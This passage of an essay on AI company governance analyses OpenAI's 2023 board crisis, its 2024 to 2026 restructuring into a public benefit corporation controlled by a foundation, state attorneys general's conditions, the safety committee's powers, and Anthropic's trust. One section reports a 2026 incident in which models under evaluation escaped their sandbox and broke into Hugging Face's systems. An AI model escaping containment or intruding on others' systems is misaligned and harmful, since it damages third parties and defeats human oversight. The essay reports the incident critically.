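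Fortune also reports that Sutskever had raised alarms about Altman's attention to the risks of AI, which is compatible with the review's finding. The disagreement over GPT-4 was about whether Altman had told the truth, but he had allegedly misreported a safety approval, and directors who cannot rely on such reports cannot supervise safety well. The crisis is still a poor test of whether a charity would stop a dangerous release, because the directors were not trying to stop one.

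### Legal control and practical power

Pollman has not applied her framework to these events in print, but her point about overlapping roles fits them well. Altman sat on the board that was supposed to supervise him. Sutskever, as a director, had to supervise his own boss. When his colleagues threatened to leave, he joined them in demanding that the board resign, including himself. The outside directors had fewer conflicts of this kind, but they depended on executives for information.

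The nonprofit's board had legal control throughout the crisis, and a majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of investors or employees. But practical power lay largely with the staff, who knew how to build the models, and with Microsoft, which supplied much of the money and computing. Together, they could have moved most of the business out of the nonprofit's control within days.

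Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy some of their shares at a valuation above $80 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. Pollman describes this kind of pressure for a chance to sell shares. But money may not have been the main motive, since many employees trusted Altman and the board had given them little reason not to. The public record doesn't show how many would have signed the employ
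letter if they had known what the directors knew, or if they had owned no shares. The board's defeat may therefore have resulted as much from its poor preparation as from any weakness in nonprofit control.

*Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023) examines the gap between legal and practical power through cases of founders who had the votes to stay in charge but left anyway. Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive although the investors who pushed him out held only 40% of the voting power. Parker Conrad, founder of the software company Zenefits, controlled three of its four board seats and still stepped down after a scandal over insurance licensing. Falling share prices, legal trouble, angry employees and bad publicity can all make staying on worse for a founder than leaving.

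At OpenAI, similar pressures worked in the founder's favour. Employee pressure overcame the directors' legal authority, much as investor pressure had overcome Kalanick's voting power. Founders in Aran and Pollman's cases, however, often had fortunes tied up in their companies, and some had borrowed against their shares, so a falling share price put them under personal pressure. OpenAI's outside directors had no such fortune at stake, but they faced losing the organisation through which they were supposed to pursue the mission.

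Aran and Pollman published a summary of the article on 29 November 2023, a week after Altman's return. They observe in it that "an ousting can be temporary" but do not mention OpenAI. They discussed the crisis on the podcast Boardroom Governance. The episode page, *Elizabeth Pollman and Yifat Aran*, lists "the OpenAI governance debacle" among the topics but does not give either guest's opinion of it.

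### When a charity is in charge

In a framework built for venture-backed companies, the participants are all assumed to want a valuable exit, even if they disagree about its timing or their share of it. Money can therefore settle many of their disputes, as SoftBank's did at Uber. OpenAI's directors could not properly accept a payment for giving up the mission. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position could be defensible for directors of a charity, though it would be extraordinary for directors of a typical startup.

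It was much weaker as a strategy. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued similar work under a board with ordinary duties to shareholders. Destroying OpenAI would have slowed that work for a while and ended the charity's control over it. The directors' power to shut down the business was useful only if the staff could not easily get the computers they needed to resume the work elsewhere.

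The charity's control also denied Microsoft the place on the board that venture investors normally have. Pollman describes startup boards as places where founders and investors share information and bargain before a conflict escalates. OpenAI kept Microsoft off the board to protect the mission, so Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal and little warning of it. It responded from outside the board by offering jobs. A seat for Microsoft might have made the crisis less sudden, but it would also have given a company with billions invested a vote on every later conflict between safety and revenue.

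Microsoft also differed from a typical venture investor. It supplied OpenAI's computing, sold products built on its models and could hire its staff. A venture fund that dislikes a board's decision can refuse to invest more money, but it usually cannot take over the work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI and the law, treats employees and large technology partners as sources of pressure on an AI company's mission. Those pressures explain the events of November 2023 better than a simple contest between a charity and its shareholders does. OpenAI's structure had denied investors votes and capped their profits, but it did not stop the staff from leaving or reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

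Fried and Reiter go further and argue that the directors' intervention damaged the mission it was meant to protect. According to Governance Intelligence's summary of their case, the dismissal endangered investors' money, partnerships and staff retention, and afterwards most of the old board and several prominent safety researchers left. The directors left as a direct result of the crisis, but the researchers left later and some may have had other reasons, so their departures are weaker evidence. The nonprofit kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but before using it, a future board would need to persuade enough of the staff to stay.

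## OpenAI's restructuring and its tests, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI's board proposed giving up the legal power that the previous board had used to remove him. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit no longer controlled. The nonprofit would own shares in it and support work in health care, education and science. Ten months later, OpenAI completed a different restructuring, in which the nonprofit kept control. This change was due in large part to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets.

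### From giving up control to keeping it

OpenAI's main reason for the first plan was money. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* quotes the company as saying that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale it had in mind. OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit could do little except control the business, but could become one of the richest charities in history if it held shares of its own. Investors had also set a deadline of about two years for OpenAI to free the business from the nonprofit, after which the $6.6 billion it had just raised would turn into debt if it had not done so.

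Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget he doubted that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment had deterred them. His larger objection was that a charity's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose. He was not sure that any amount of money would let OpenAI's nonprofit fulfill its purpose without control of the business.

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, made a similar case in an open letter to the two attorneys general. The nonprofit's charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, and building AGI is only one way to do that. If an ordinary PBC took over, its directors would owe the public no enforceable duty, and shareholders could sue them for paying too little attention to profit. The coalition therefore called the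 transfer of control "ultra vires", or beyond the nonprofit's powers. In Pollman's history, that doctrine faded as business charters came to permit anything lawful. A charity's charter still has a specific purpose, so the argument has more force here than against a typical company.

The coalition also asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. OpenAI (2025) responded to a critics' petition in a letter to California's attorney general, saying it was "fully compliant with its legal obligations".

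By then OpenAI had changed its plan. On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC and own a large share of it, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. It still planned to remove the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. But if competition had made an enormous windfall unlikely, keeping the cap would have cost investors little.

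A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that "control" of a PBC could give the nonprofit much less power than it already had. Under the existing operating agreement, the nonprofit managed the business directly, and the business had to put the mission ahead of profit. As a shareholder, the nonprofit would only choose directors, who would have the ordinary duty to balance the mission and profit. If those directors approved a risky release on that basis, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would owe the same duty and might make the same decision. The attorneys general would also lose influence, because their authority extends only to the nonprofit's board. The coalition asked OpenAI to write a mission-first duty into the PBC's charter.

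OpenAI completed the third version on 28 October 2025, creating OpenAI Group PBC under the renamed OpenAI Foundation. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. That was 26% of the company, according to Not For Private Gain, and far more than the $30 billion the press had reported in January. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

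In exchange, the public lost the Foundation's claim to profits above the cap and an earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI itself. The coalition worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation's shares also do this to some extent, since a delay that hurts the business makes the Foundation poorer.

### What the attorneys general obtained

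The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the state agreed not to object. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on very similar terms. Neither party can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court will hear any dispute over it.

Stockholders elect the directors of an ordinary PBC, but at OpenAI the Foundation holds special Class N stock that gives its board the sole power to appoint them. The Foundation owns 26% of the company. Directors can be removed by the Foundation or by a two-thirds vote of stockholders, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation's 26% counts in that vote, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would require the holders of about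 90% of the remaining shares to agree, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, in most cases, create new stock that votes on directors. An ordinary PBC can change its public benefit with the approval of its board and a majority of the voting stock. OpenAI's protection lasts only while the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, which the Foundation's board may decide to give up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its own rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the decision.

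OpenAI departs furthest from the ordinary PBC in safety decisions. Instead of balancing interests, as an ordinary PBC's directors must, OpenAI's directors must consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. These final terms are stricter than the promise Taylor (2025) made in September, in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, that the mission would guide safety decisions.

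If the invented company Tern had this rule, its directors could not count the drug maker's $200 million as a benefit to stockholders. The obvious way around the rule would be to argue, as a charity's board might, that the money would pay for safety research. The rule also covers only safety and security issues, so directors would still do the ordinary balancing on everything else. The coalition regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, for example, and OpenAI has not published its own account of which issues count as safety and security.

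Fisch and Davidoff Solomon wanted PBCs to specify which goal comes first when two conflict, and OpenAI's charter now does so for one class of decisions. Pollman appears to have published nothing on the restructuring, but the clause's origin resembles that of the early charters in her history, which recorded a bargain between a company and a state. In OpenAI's case, state officials agreed not to oppose a deal worth billions to investors, and in return OpenAI accepted charter terms it had not originally offered.

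OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which Delaware law does not require of a PBC. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and reviews how the whole enterprise develops and releases models. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The memorandum calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety actions. In an ordinary PBC, executives would make these decisions under a board that stockholders elect.

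The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. That partly addresses a weakness of the 2023 board, whose outside members depended on executives to tell them what was happening. But nearly all the other directors serve on both boards. They must put the mission first in one role and usually balance it against profit in the other. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, said in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

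The agreements require annual training on these conflicting duties and a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

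The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish these principles, and according to Delaware's summary, the PBC uses them to carry out its mission. But the commitment does not appear in the PBC's legal charter, and the coalition believes it must appear there to be legally binding on the company.

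### Who could take OpenAI to court

If OpenAI's directors gave the mission too little weight in a pricing decision, where the ordinary balancing duty still applies, shareholders would need to hold 2% of the company together to sue. Based on the Foundation's stake, the company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so a 2% holding would have been worth about $10 billion. An employee with $5 million of stock would need roughly 2,000 colleagues with the same amount to join the suit. The Foundation could sue alone, but it could more easily replace the directors.

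If OpenAI listed its shares, the $2 million threshold for listed companies would apply, and the same employee could sue alone. Delaware's threshold is written only for suits over the balancing duty, so it is unclear whether it would also apply to a suit claiming that directors had broken OpenAI's mission-only rule. The right to sue has also had little practical effect so far. According to the coalition's May 2025 letter, no reported case had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit mission since the law passed more than a decade earlier.

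Even then, people without stock would depend on the attorney general, who represents a charity's beneficiaries under Delaware law. In OpenAI's case, the beneficiaries are "all of humanity". If the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could accuse the Foundation's directors of breaching their duty. They could not bring that accusation against the directors of an ordinary PBC, which is the strongest legal argument for keeping a charity at the top of OpenAI's structure.

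Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, tried to enforce the nonprofit's promises himself by suing for breach of charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself, as Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) reported that day. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026), the decision did not resolve whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The verdict therefore removed an immediate legal threat to the restructuring without vindicating it.

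### The safety committee in practice

The trial produced some of the best public evidence on whether the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no pushback. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony and the 2023 dismissal are evidence against that claim, though the dismissal ended badly. But Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the public still has few details of when or why the committee intervened.

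An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was a harder test. Models under evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. It did not realise that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach until a week had passed and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

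The coalition lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of incidents like this one. The question is fair, but a bad safety decision does not prove that anyone was thinking about stockholders, since the staff may simply have misjudged the danger.

The incident happened during testing, so the committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented it. The committee also oversees development, but its members could act only if someone told them about the problem, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. They are part-time directors, and as of September the coalition had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is probably accurate day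 to day, but under the agreements the Foundation is supposed to check the PBC's work.

### Can mission directors do too much?

Most critics fear that such directors will do too little. Fried and Reiter, who call them "agents without principals", think they may also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for serving a goal as open-ended as the good of humanity.

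Fried and Reiter's precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades the two settled their disagreements privately. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever securities, and during the dispute Unilever lost far more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and count Altman's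 dismissal as the second example.

Two cases are a small sample, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. The Ben & Jerry's case is also arguably a reason to give mission directors more authority, since Unilever could defeat them because it controlled the operations while they controlled the mission. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can hold the Foundation's directors to account even though investors cannot. In 2023, the directors dismissed the chief executive, which threatened the whole company. The safety committee can now delay a single model instead, and staff are much less likely to revolt over a month's delay.

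Fried and Reiter's point about competition is harder to answer. If mission directors make one company give up a profitable but dangerous product, a rival without such directors can sell it, so even excellent directors at OpenAI would protect the public only from harm caused by OpenAI.

Weiss, whose doubts about these structures are closer to the usual criticism, also asks when public authorities should stop companies from weakening them, as critics urged in OpenAI's case. According to a University of Texas School of Law summary of his comments, corporate law professor Jens Dammann thinks such an arrangement could shield an AI company's safety commitment from shareholders after a public offering, but that the tension may become hard to manage if financial results worsen. Both fears could prove right about the same board, since directors who approve one doubtful release after another under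 financial pressure may eventually lose patience and do something drastic.

Anthropic uses a trust where OpenAI has a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake, appoints and removes four of the company's seven directors. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to Stokel-Walker. Writing before the listing, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the trustees. This power makes a repeat of November 2023 less dangerous for investors, but it also gives the trustees a reason not to offend investors. If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors could not use the switch without them, and the trust's independence would depend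 heavily on the founders' goodwill. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders with $2 million of stock between them can sue over its balancing duty, which OpenAI's shareholders cannot yet do. But no charity controls Anthropic, so state attorneys general do not have the power over its mission that they have over OpenAI's.
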